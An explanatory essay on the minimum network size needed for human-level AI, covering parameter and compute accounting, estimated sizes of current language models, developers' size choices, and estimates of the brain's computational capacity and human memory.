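# The minimum network size for human-level AI, and what enlargement does to capability and speed

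## What does it mean to ask how large a human-level network must be?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have from under a billion to well over a trillion parameters. Nobody knows how many parameters a network needs to do the intellectual work of a capable person. Serious guesses range from a few billion to many trillions, partly because people mean different things by "large" and especially by "human-level".

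### What a parameter costs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens in their dataset, or about 0.7 words per token (three quarters is the usual rule of thumb). To write one token, the model runs once through all its layers, from input to output, which is called a forward pass. It then adds the token to the text and runs again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand forward passes, one after another.

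The cost of a forward pass follows from what a parameter does. Nearly every parameter is a multiplier: the network multiplies some incoming number by it and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Researchers call one such operation on decimal numbers a FLOP, so the rule of thumb is

forward pass ≈ 2 × (parameters in use) FLOP per token.

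The appendix on computation in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter, as does *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). A forward pass for one token therefore takes about 6 billion FLOP in a model with 3 billion parameters and about 100 billion in a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token. A thousand-token answer takes about 6 trillion FLOP with the smaller model and 100 trillion with the larger one.

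The rule leaves out part of attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with the earlier ones. Those comparisons involve no parameters of their own, and they get more expensive as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues put the whole cost at

2N + 2 × (layers) × (tokens of text) × (width),

where N is the number of parameters and the width is how many numbers the network carries from layer to layer for each token. With the standard proportions in their paper, N is 12 × (layers) × (width)². The attention term therefore catches up with the 2N term once the text is twelve times as long as the network is wide. For a width of 4,096, that happens at about 49,000 tokens, roughly a short novel. Newer designs cut this cost a lot. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that stretching the text from about four thousand tokens to a million raises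 the cost of each written token by only a quarter. For rough work, the 2-FLOP rule is fine.

### Four things people call size

A dense network uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models are instead mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of the network into many parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Such a model has two parameter counts, the total and the number active for any one token. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced both a dense model with 3 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion, of which 41 billion are active. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro, activates a smaller share, 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 3%.

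Memory is another measure, and it depends on how precisely the developer stores each number. EleutherAI, a research group, gives 4, 2 or 1 bytes per parameter for the common formats, plus up to about 20% overhead when the model runs. DeepSeek stores the parameters of V4-Pro's experts in only 4 bits each, or half a byte. A further measure is FLOP/s, the arithmetic done per second while the model is running, which depends on how fast one wants the answer.

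Here is how a 3-billion-parameter dense model compares with a model of roughly V4-Pro's shape:

| | 3B dense | 1.6T total, 50B active | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 3 billion | 1.6 trillion | 530 |
| Active parameters | 3 billion | 50 billion | 17 |
| Memory at half a byte per parameter | 1.5 GB | 800 GB | 530 |
| FLOP/s at 20 tokens a second | 120 billion | 2 trillion | 17 |

So the second model is 17 times larger or 530 times larger, and someone who says "it's only 50 billion parameters" and someone who says "it's over a trillion" can be talking about the same machine. Total parameters limit how much the network can store and which hardware it fits on. Active parameters set how much work goes into each token. (The last row is arithmetic, not a hardware specification, because a real chip also spends time fetching the parameters from memory.)

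Even these categories can be ambiguous. V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters per token when processing input and 16 billion when generating output, and DeepSeek counts the 552 billion parameters in the main network separately from another 196 billion that serve as a kind of lookup memory. Published totals can also change. The model card for V4-Pro's final release lists 1.7 trillion parameters, up from 1.6 trillion on the preview's card, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. When developers publish no figures, outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI, a research institute whose database feeds Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, gives an error range of a factor of 3 in either direction for its most confident entries and a factor of about 31 for its speculative ones.

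### Running a network and training one

Training takes more computation per token than running the model does. After each forward pass, the training program works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice the computation of the forward pass. The total is about 6 FLOP per active parameter per training token. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP, before any later fine-tuning. A single copy of the model writing 20 tokens a second would take nearly 160,000 years to do that much computation. The developer does this training once, and each answer after that requires only its forward passes.

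The network size that trains most efficiently is larger than the smallest size that could hold the result. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks reach a given level of performance from fewer examples, and that a developer with a fixed computing budget does best to train a very large model and stop well before it has learned all it could. Such a model is larger than its abilities require. A developer can then use its outputs to train a smaller model, a method called distillation.

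"How large must the network be?" might refer to the network that finally runs, or to the largest network anyone had to train along the way. If a 3-billion-parameter model passed for a capable office worker after learning from a trillion-parameter teacher, this would show that 3 billion parameters are enough to run such a system, but not that anyone could have built it without the teacher.

### Whose level?

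Researchers mostly discuss human-level AI under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they disagree about what level of ability it requires. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed five levels. An "emerging" AGI matches an unskilled person or does slightly better. A "competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A system at the highest level beats everybody. They would compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English writing would be compared with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Do we already have AGI?*, defends the comparison with skilled people by arguing that employers don't fill most jobs with randomly selected people.

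Other definitions set different thresholds. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score systems on ten abilities borrowed from human intelligence testing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. They say explicitly that this measures a human-level mind and does not predict which jobs a system could take over. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, separates a "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from a "full AGI", which can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder reported that he expects three to six years between the two.

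AI Impacts (2014), a research group, points out that "human-level" can mean matching a person at any cost and speed, or matching a person for what a person costs. An enormous network might meet the first definition but be too expensive to meet the second.

The size required depends on which human the network must match, and a more expert human may not require a larger network. An average worker is a generalist who can handle email, a confused customer and a broken spreadsheet in one morning. An expert knows one field in far more depth but covers a narrower range of tasks, so a network could quite possibly match the expert with fewer parameters than it would need to match the generalist. Morris and colleagues already class AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish as superhuman at their single tasks, and both are far smaller than a leading language model.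 Nobody has a good account of how the minds of people who invent new science differ from those of other experts, so estimates of the size needed to match them are mostly guesswork.

Some researchers reject human ability as a benchmark for AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way, and that AI should be measured by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. On that view, the useful question would be how large a network must be to learn quickly, rather than how large it must be to have a particular set of skills.

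### The smallest network under which conditions?

Even if everyone agreed to use the average worker as the standard, the smallest network that meets it would still depend on what else is held fixed, including how the developer trains the network. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash, before its final stages of training, has knowledge, reasoning and coding abilities comparable to V4-Pro's at the same stage, with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. These results come from the company's own tests, and it concedes that the finished model still trails giant models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. But the reports on the two models came out in the same year, so a minimum size inferred from current models can be out of date within a year.

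More computation while answering can also make up for fewer parameters, but so far only on some kinds of work. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, V4-Pro's smaller counterpart with 284 billion parameters (13 billion active), gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when it is allowed more thinking tokens. It remains weaker on knowledge and falls behind on the hardest tasks that require many steps of independent action.

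The size required also depends on tools and outside memory. A network that can call a calculator doesn't have to store arithmetic, and one with a search engine can leave out a lot of facts. Whether this is fair depends on which tools the human is allowed. One of Todd's readers objected to his essay on the grounds that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with software such as Mathematica. A fair comparison has to give both sides the same time and equipment, or at least state the difference.

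Existing models can set an upper bound on the minimum size but not a lower one. If a network with 50 billion active parameters does an expert's job, then 50 billion is enough for that job. If every existing 3-billion-parameter model fails at it, we learn only that nobody has yet found a way to train one that succeeds. A lower bound would require a different sort of argument, for instance about how much information a parameter can physically hold.

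### What the extra parameters might be for

Added capacity could improve a network's intuition, its planning or its memory, and these words need narrower meanings than they have in conversation.

Intuition here means what a network gets right in a single forward pass, without writing out steps or searching. V4-Pro has 61 layers, according to SemiAnalysis, so each pass gives it 61 successive stages of computation. Planning means working through steps or alternatives before answering, which lets the model spread a problem over thousands of passes. DeepSeek's model card for V4 makes much the same distinction, describing the non-thinking mode as fast, intuitive answering and the next mode up as deliberate logical analysis. Planning still depends on intuition, because each step of a plan comes from forward passes, and a network with poor intuition will tend to pick poor steps.

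Memory is stored information the system can use. It can be held in the parameters, in the text the model is currently processing, or in an outside store such as a database. More parameters give a model more room to store information in the parameters, but they don't by themselves let it learn something new and remember it days later. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

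There are two main views of what today's large networks use their size for. The first is that most of it reflects stored facts and wasteful training. On this view, a network that learns by predicting internet text has to absorb a huge amount of trivia, and a much smaller one could reason just as well if it looked the trivia up. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls such a model a "cognitive core". The second view is that size improves judgement and breadth, because knowing a great deal is part of what lets a mind notice that a problem in one field resembles a problem in another. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or training computation, would then describe a real gain in ability as well as in stored facts. If the first view is right, a small model with a search engine and time to think should match a very large one at nearly everything,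 but if the second is right, it should keep failing at problems where the hard part is knowing what to look up.

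## How large are the leading models, and why that large?

Between 2018 and 2023 the leading language models became roughly 15,000 times larger. They then shrank by a factor of about ten, and have since grown back. Developers have published only some of these sizes. The rest are estimates, a few of them based on little more than rumor.

### Up, down and up again

OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion. OpenAI never published the size of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The usual estimate is 1.8 trillion, about ten times the size of GPT-3. At that pace, the largest models of late 2024 would have been approaching 10 trillion.

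Instead they got smaller. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model, about 400 billion. Those two figures are guesses. His firmer evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters (or "weights") anyone can download and count. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both had better overall benchmark results than the original GPT-4. So unless the 1.8 trillion estimate for GPT-4 is wildly wrong, it took less than two years for networks less than a tenth of its size to match it on benchmarks.

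Open-weight models have grown a great deal since then:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 100% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion | 3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
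| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 5% |

The V4-Pro figures come from the model card that DeepSeek published with the preview, and the K3 figures come from *Kimi K3*, the model card from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The figures for Mistral Large 4 are slightly less certain because Mistral AI's product page, *Mistral Large 4*, describes a mixture-of-experts model but gives no parameter count. The numbers in the table come from technical documentation cited in a Brazilian news report, Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). Mistral plans to release the weights on October 27, which would let anyone check them.

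GPT-3, released in 2020, was dense, meaning that all 175 billion of its parameters were active. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters in total, but only 104 billion are active. Every model in the table has fewer active parameters than GPT-3 had.

There are plenty of rumours about the size of the closed models of 2026. In August, *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a column on the Chinese business site TMTPost, said that GPT-6 would reportedly have 10 trillion parameters, and put GPT-5.6 at 3 to 5 trillion and Anthropic's Mythos 5 at nearly 8 trillion. It named no source for these figures and at one point attributed Mythos 5 to OpenAI. It also said that a model called Astra had not yet reached 10 trillion, as though Astra were a different model from GPT-6, but OpenAI launched it the next month as GPT-6 Astra. None of these numbers should be used as evidence of how large a network has to be.

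A more useful example from the same column is M6, which Alibaba's research arm scaled to 10 trillion parameters in November 2021. Alibaba trained it in ten days on 512 chips, using an extremely sparse design, and according to the column it can't beat even today's small open models. A network with 10 trillion parameters has existed for almost five years without reaching human-level ability.

### Estimating size from price and speed

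Outsiders can't count a closed model's parameters, but they can see its price and measure how fast it produces text. On the same hardware, a larger model needs more arithmetic and has to fetch more parameters from memory for each token, so it costs more to run, writes more slowly, or both. Erdil worked backwards from price and speed to estimate model size.

Erdil estimated from OpenAI's prices and output speeds that GPT-4o has roughly 200 billion parameters, though he warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote at most 55 tokens a second, and $10 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which wrote 100 to 150. Erdil compared these figures with an Epoch model of the cost of running GPT-4, and hypothetical smaller versions of it, on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip per hour.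 He found that GPT-4o had to be around an eighth of GPT-4's size to comfortably write more than 100 tokens a second at OpenAI's price.

Erdil's estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain, because he partly assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, and nobody outside the company knew its profit margin. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and delivered about 60 tokens a second. Erdil conceded that a company with a very well optimised setup might break even at that price and speed while running a model as large as the original GPT-4.

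The relation of price and speed to size has also changed since 2024. An article from the time of K3's launch, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, gives K3's speed as 62 tokens a second, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, though K3 is seven times Sonnet's estimated size. Mistral Large 4 costs $2.10 per million output tokens, about a fifth of GPT-4o's old price, though it has about five times GPT-4o's estimated parameters. Applying the 2024 comparisons to these models would give totals that are far too low. The relation has changed because chips have improved, developers store parameters in fewer bits, and sparse networks do much less computation per token than their total parameter counts suggest.

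Even the active count is hard to guess. Before Moonshot released K3's weights, the same article estimated that 50 billion parameters were active, less than half the true figure of 104 billion. Moonshot had announced that K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and 16/896 of 2.8 trillion is exactly 50 billion. The estimate probably came from this calculation, which leaves out the attention layers and other parts of the network that run for every token.

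### Estimating size from obscure facts

A model can't work out the year a minor bridge opened. If it reliably answers many such questions, it must have stored the answers, and stored facts take up parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this to estimate the sizes of closed models.

Li, who works at the start-up Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some ask when a university or museum was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. In the hardest tiers, some of these researchers have only a few dozen citations. Li put the questions to open models of known size and fitted a straight line,

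score = a × log₁₀(parameters) + b,

so that every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points. He could then take a closed model's score and read its size off the line. In the first version of the paper he used 89 open models, and the line fitted them well, with an R² of 0.917, which means that size accounted for about 92% of the variation in their scores. It gave 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, a number that soon circulated widely.

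Two outside researchers then reran Li's code and found two serious problems, one of them in the scoring. Li took marks off for wrong answers, so a small model that guessed a lot could score below zero on the hard tiers. He wrote that he had kept these negative scores, but his code raised them to zero. That raised the small models' scores and flattened the line, to about 15 points for each tenfold increase in size. With the negative scores restored, a tenfold increase was worth about 28 points. The slope matters a lot when the line is extended beyond the largest open models. A 10-point lead implies a model nearly five times larger on the flatter line, but only 2.3 times larger on the steeper one.

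The questions were also a problem. The two researchers flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, mostly hard ones, often because several people or places shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The researchers took the drop as evidence that the method was too sensitive to the analyst's choices to give a trustworthy figure for any one model, and they didn't present the new estimate as the true size.

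Li agreed. When he varied the scoring rules and the set of open models, he got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, and he said he should have reported a range from the start. In his revised paper, he drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 flawed questions and uses 93 open models. His new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li says even this interval is probably too narrow, because he had only two data points above about a trillion parameters to fit the upper end of the line.

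Refusals also distort the results. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, but he doesn't believe the model shrank. The later versions more often decline to answer when unsure, and the test counts that as not knowing. He therefore treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

The two methods disagree about how much smaller GPT-4o is than GPT-4. Li reports scores of 68.6% for GPT-4 and 65.4% for GPT-4o, which correspond on his line to roughly 620 billion and 390 billion parameters. The usual figures, 1.8 trillion and 200 billion, are both within his margin of error, which is a factor of about three in either direction. But Li's estimates put GPT-4o at more than half of GPT-4's size, while Erdil puts it at an eighth. GPT-4o might have learned more facts per parameter, or one of the estimates might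 be wrong, and only OpenAI could confirm which.

Among models of the same size, newer ones are no better at recalling rare facts than older ones, a finding that held up under every test the critics tried. In the revised paper, which covers 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, rare-fact scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over a similar period, scores at a given size on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. The GPQA figure is weaker evidence because it relies on 30 models and on results that the developers reported themselves, and some of the rise may come from training aimed at that sort of test. Still, the gap is large. Developers have learned to get much more reasoning out of a network of a given size, but not to fit more obscure facts into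 it. If a human-level network has to know a lot of obscure facts, better training may not make it much smaller.

### Why developers pick the sizes they do

Training a model takes 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and running it takes 2. The total compute spent running the model therefore passes the compute spent training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that happens at 30 trillion.

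Suppose a company has enough computing power to train either a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens or one with 50 billion on 20 trillion. Either training run takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If users then run 100 trillion tokens through the model, the larger one needs another 20 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the smaller one 10 × 10²⁴. Choosing the smaller model therefore saves more computation than the whole training run took. The smaller model will probably be a little worse, but the company can use some of the saved computation to train it for longer.

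Erdil thinks this largely explains why models shrank after GPT-4. ChatGPT brought in far more users than the companies had planned for, so running costs mattered more than when developers chose GPT-4's size. Meta, for example, kept its main model at 70 billion parameters from Llama 2 to Llama 3 and used the additional computation to train on more data. Developers had also switched from the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues to the later Chinchilla law, which recommends smaller models and more data for the same budget.

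Distillation also helped models shrink. Erdil suspects that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from larger, unreleased models, though neither company has confirmed it. If he is right, the models customers used shrank more than the largest models developers had.

Developers then built models that reason at length before they answer. If such a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees, it produces eleven tokens where an older model produced one, so generating each token cheaply and quickly became more valuable. Developers also began to use computation to generate training text, which improves a model without enlarging it.

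Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, because the switch to Chinchilla could happen only once and better chips make larger models affordable. He also argued that, given the same large budget for thinking, a bigger model usually makes better use of it, because small models have trouble keeping track of long texts and miss subtler patterns. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Among the open models in the table, the first to pass GPT-4's estimated size was Kimi K3, in July 2026. Nobody outside the companies knows when, or whether, a closed model did.

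Sparse designs let developers return to large parameter totals with less computation. If a developer adds experts but keeps the number of active parameters fixed, the arithmetic per token hardly changes, but the model often improves. Moonshot reported such gains for Kimi K2, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of these designs. The survey also explains what limits this approach. As the number of experts grows, choosing among them takes more computation, moving data takes more time, and eventually each expert gets too few tokens at once to keep the hardware busy. All the experts must also fit in memory, which for K3 means about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter.

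Price also limits model size. Erdil estimated that a company could run a model with 100 trillion parameters on 2024 hardware at 10 to 20 tokens a second, for around $3,000 per million output tokens. He reckoned that this price approaches what a person would charge for the same work. He speculated that customers would mostly choose models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reason for longer.

Developers often release several sizes of model in a single generation, with a large one for customers who will pay for the best results and smaller ones for those who won't. Mistral AI launched Mistral Large 3 with three small models, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters, and promoted the small ones on performance for the price. DeepSeek offers V4 in two sizes, one more than five times as large as the other. The totals of 1 to 3 trillion parameters in today's leading open models reflect what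 their developers can afford to train and what customers will pay to run. Developers didn't choose these sizes by looking for the smallest network that could do the work, and models got better even when developers cut sizes sharply after GPT-4.

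## What does the human brain show about the size required?

The human brain is the only system everyone agrees can do human-level work. It has about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons, connected by 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. A synapse is a bit like a parameter, because its strength sets how much one neuron affects the next. If one synapse counted as one parameter, the brain would be 36 to 360 times the size of Kimi K3. But nobody knows whether they are equivalent, so most researchers who use the brain for comparison ask how much arithmetic per second a computer would need to match it.

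Like any existing AI model, the brain can set only an upper bound on the size needed. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) compares this to planning a brick bridge over a river when the only existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks. You know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether a better engineer could manage with 20,000.

### From synapses to arithmetic

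Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method starts from how neurons signal. A neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels to its synapses. At each synapse the spike nudges the voltage of the next neuron up or down, and a neuron whose voltage gets high enough fires a spike of its own. To estimate the arithmetic needed to reproduce this, Carlsmith multiplies three numbers:

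synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse.

For the number of synapses he uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, the range of most published counts.

Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Many earlier estimates assumed 10 or even 100, and some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second. He uses a lower average because each spike takes energy. He relies on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings have probably made average firing rates look higher than they are, because electrodes tend to pick up the active neurons.

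The third number, the FLOP per spike, is the least certain. In the simplest model, a spike adds the strength of the synapse to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. But real synapses sometimes fail to pass on the signal, and their effect rises and fades over several milliseconds. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover such complications.

Multiplying the low numbers gives 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks this range also covers the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. It allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. He guesses that learning fits within the range too, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. The brain also sends signals in other ways, such as by chemicals that diffuse between cells, but most of these are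 slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, so he doubts that they would add much to the total.

In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith says it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

### How far to trust the range

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* also estimates the first two numbers. It multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ signals per second. This range falls within Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. The agreement is only mild support, because Carlsmith consulted AI Impacts' work on firing rates when he chose his own.

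A better test would avoid counting synapses. Carlsmith tries one that starts from a network that can sort photographs into a thousand categories. It needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise roughly ten images a second, so matching their pace takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then guesses what share of the brain does comparable work and how much better a person is than the network. This gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, but he calls the guesses "very made-up". Estimates based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

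Neuroscientists don't know which details of a neuron matter. One published model of a single neuron is so detailed that scaling it up to the whole brain would imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling every one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a lower number more convincing than the reasons to expect a higher one, though he admits that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low numbers.

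The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, even though there was clearly enough computing power to do so. So 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could well be enough for a human-level machine even if nobody knows how to program one.

The estimate also doesn't translate directly into a number of parameters. By the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a given amount of arithmetic per second could run a large network slowly or a small one quickly:

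| Carlsmith's range | FLOP/s | Active parameters at 20 tokens a second | Active parameters at 200 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 10¹³ | 250 billion | 25 billion |
| Central figure | 10¹⁵ | 25 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| High end | 10¹⁷ | 2,500 trillion | 250 trillion |

The brain doesn't write tokens, so neither column is the correct one. Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, uses about 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s when it writes 62 tokens a second. That reaches the bottom of the range, but the central figure is almost 80 times higher.

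### Could a gaming computer do it?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks Carlsmith's numbers are too cautious. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimates the hardware needed to run an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after the method for building one becomes widely known. He gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC sold in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

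Byrnes lowers all three of Carlsmith's numbers. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, because the higher count seems to assume that all neurons have as many synapses as the big ones in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1. He also sees no need for more than 1 FLOP per spike, citing a theory that much of what happens in a neuron's branches amounts to simple AND and OR operations. He therefore means his 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a generous upper limit, and it is only slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s that an RTX 4090 graphics card can do.

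He expects the true figure to be well below the ceiling, because copying a machine's parts is a wasteful way of doing what the machine does. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would take orders of magnitude longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes added a real case in 2025. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster. Yet imperfect imitations had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

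Byrnes thinks that understanding the brain's methods and programming them sensibly might be 100 times more efficient than simulating neurons, though he says he is stating this without justification. The games console illustrates what is possible once somebody understands the original machine, since engineers designed the console and knew what its parts were for. Nobody understands the cortex that well yet, so this gain in efficiency isn't yet available.

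His own biggest worry is similar. Researchers might miss an important principle that the brain uses, build human-level AI anyway by making the network enormous, and still not have found the principle several years later. He then lists unknown unknowns, the possibility that his argument about memory is badly confused, and the possibility that people will settle on a needlessly complicated algorithm when one small part of it produces all the results.

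### What an adult remembers

A graphics card has to store the network in memory as well as do the arithmetic. If an AI needed one byte for every synapse in the human brain, it would take up 100 terabytes or more, thousands of times what an RTX 4090 can hold. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on people storing far less information than their synapse count suggests.

The classic evidence comes from Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*. Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, measured what people retained and ignored the brain's hardware. As Merkle (1988) describes in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests were often multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would show up. To correct for lucky guesses,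 many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material. Landauer divided the information retained by the time spent studying and got about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime this comes to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

A billion bits is small enough to fit in a network with fewer than a billion parameters, at a few bits per parameter. For language alone, *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits. Nearly all of this is the meanings of words, and grammar accounts for only about 700 bits.

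But Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle, as Merkle points out. His tests also recorded only what people could show they remembered, and using those memories might take much more machinery than storing them. Landauer made this distinction in the title of a 1988 reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. In the original paper, he had speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than its memories require. If he was right, a machine with room for only a billion bits might hold everything a person knows but be very bad at using it.

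Byrnes reaches a larger figure by a different method. He guesses that about 10% of the cortex stores the kind of information a language model also stores, such as vocabulary, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. GPT-3 would take up about 100 gigabytes after compression, and he guesses that it contains 100 times more of this information than any person knows. That tenth of the cortex would then hold about 1 gigabyte, and the whole cortex about 10. As a rough check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which he thinks is, if anything, too much.

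The weakest part of the argument is the guess that GPT-3 knows 100 times more than a person. One reader objected that it assumes a 2022 language model already had everything needed for human-level language, when the dispute was about how much is needed. Byrnes replies that humans are better mainly at figuring out how to do unfamiliar things, and he doesn't think this takes much stored information.

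Byrnes raised his limit on the total from 10 gigabytes to 100 in June 2024, after another reader brought up Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised 9,000 or more books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that this much text would take about 3 gigabytes in an efficient format, and possibly much more, since Peek also memorised phone books, which are hard to compress. Three gigabytes is about 24 times Landauer's billion bits. Peek was not a typical adult, but his brain was made of the same kind of tissue, so two bits per second can't be a hard limit on how fast such tissue can store information.

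Byrnes says the correction has little effect on his conclusion, because he had allowed a wide margin. But it makes the fit much tighter, since an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can hold 10 gigabytes but not 100. The card can also read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second but 100 gigabytes only ten times. Byrnes would answer that a mind doesn't consult everything it knows for every thought. People often need a reminder before an old memory comes back, which suggests that most of what they know is dormant at any moment.

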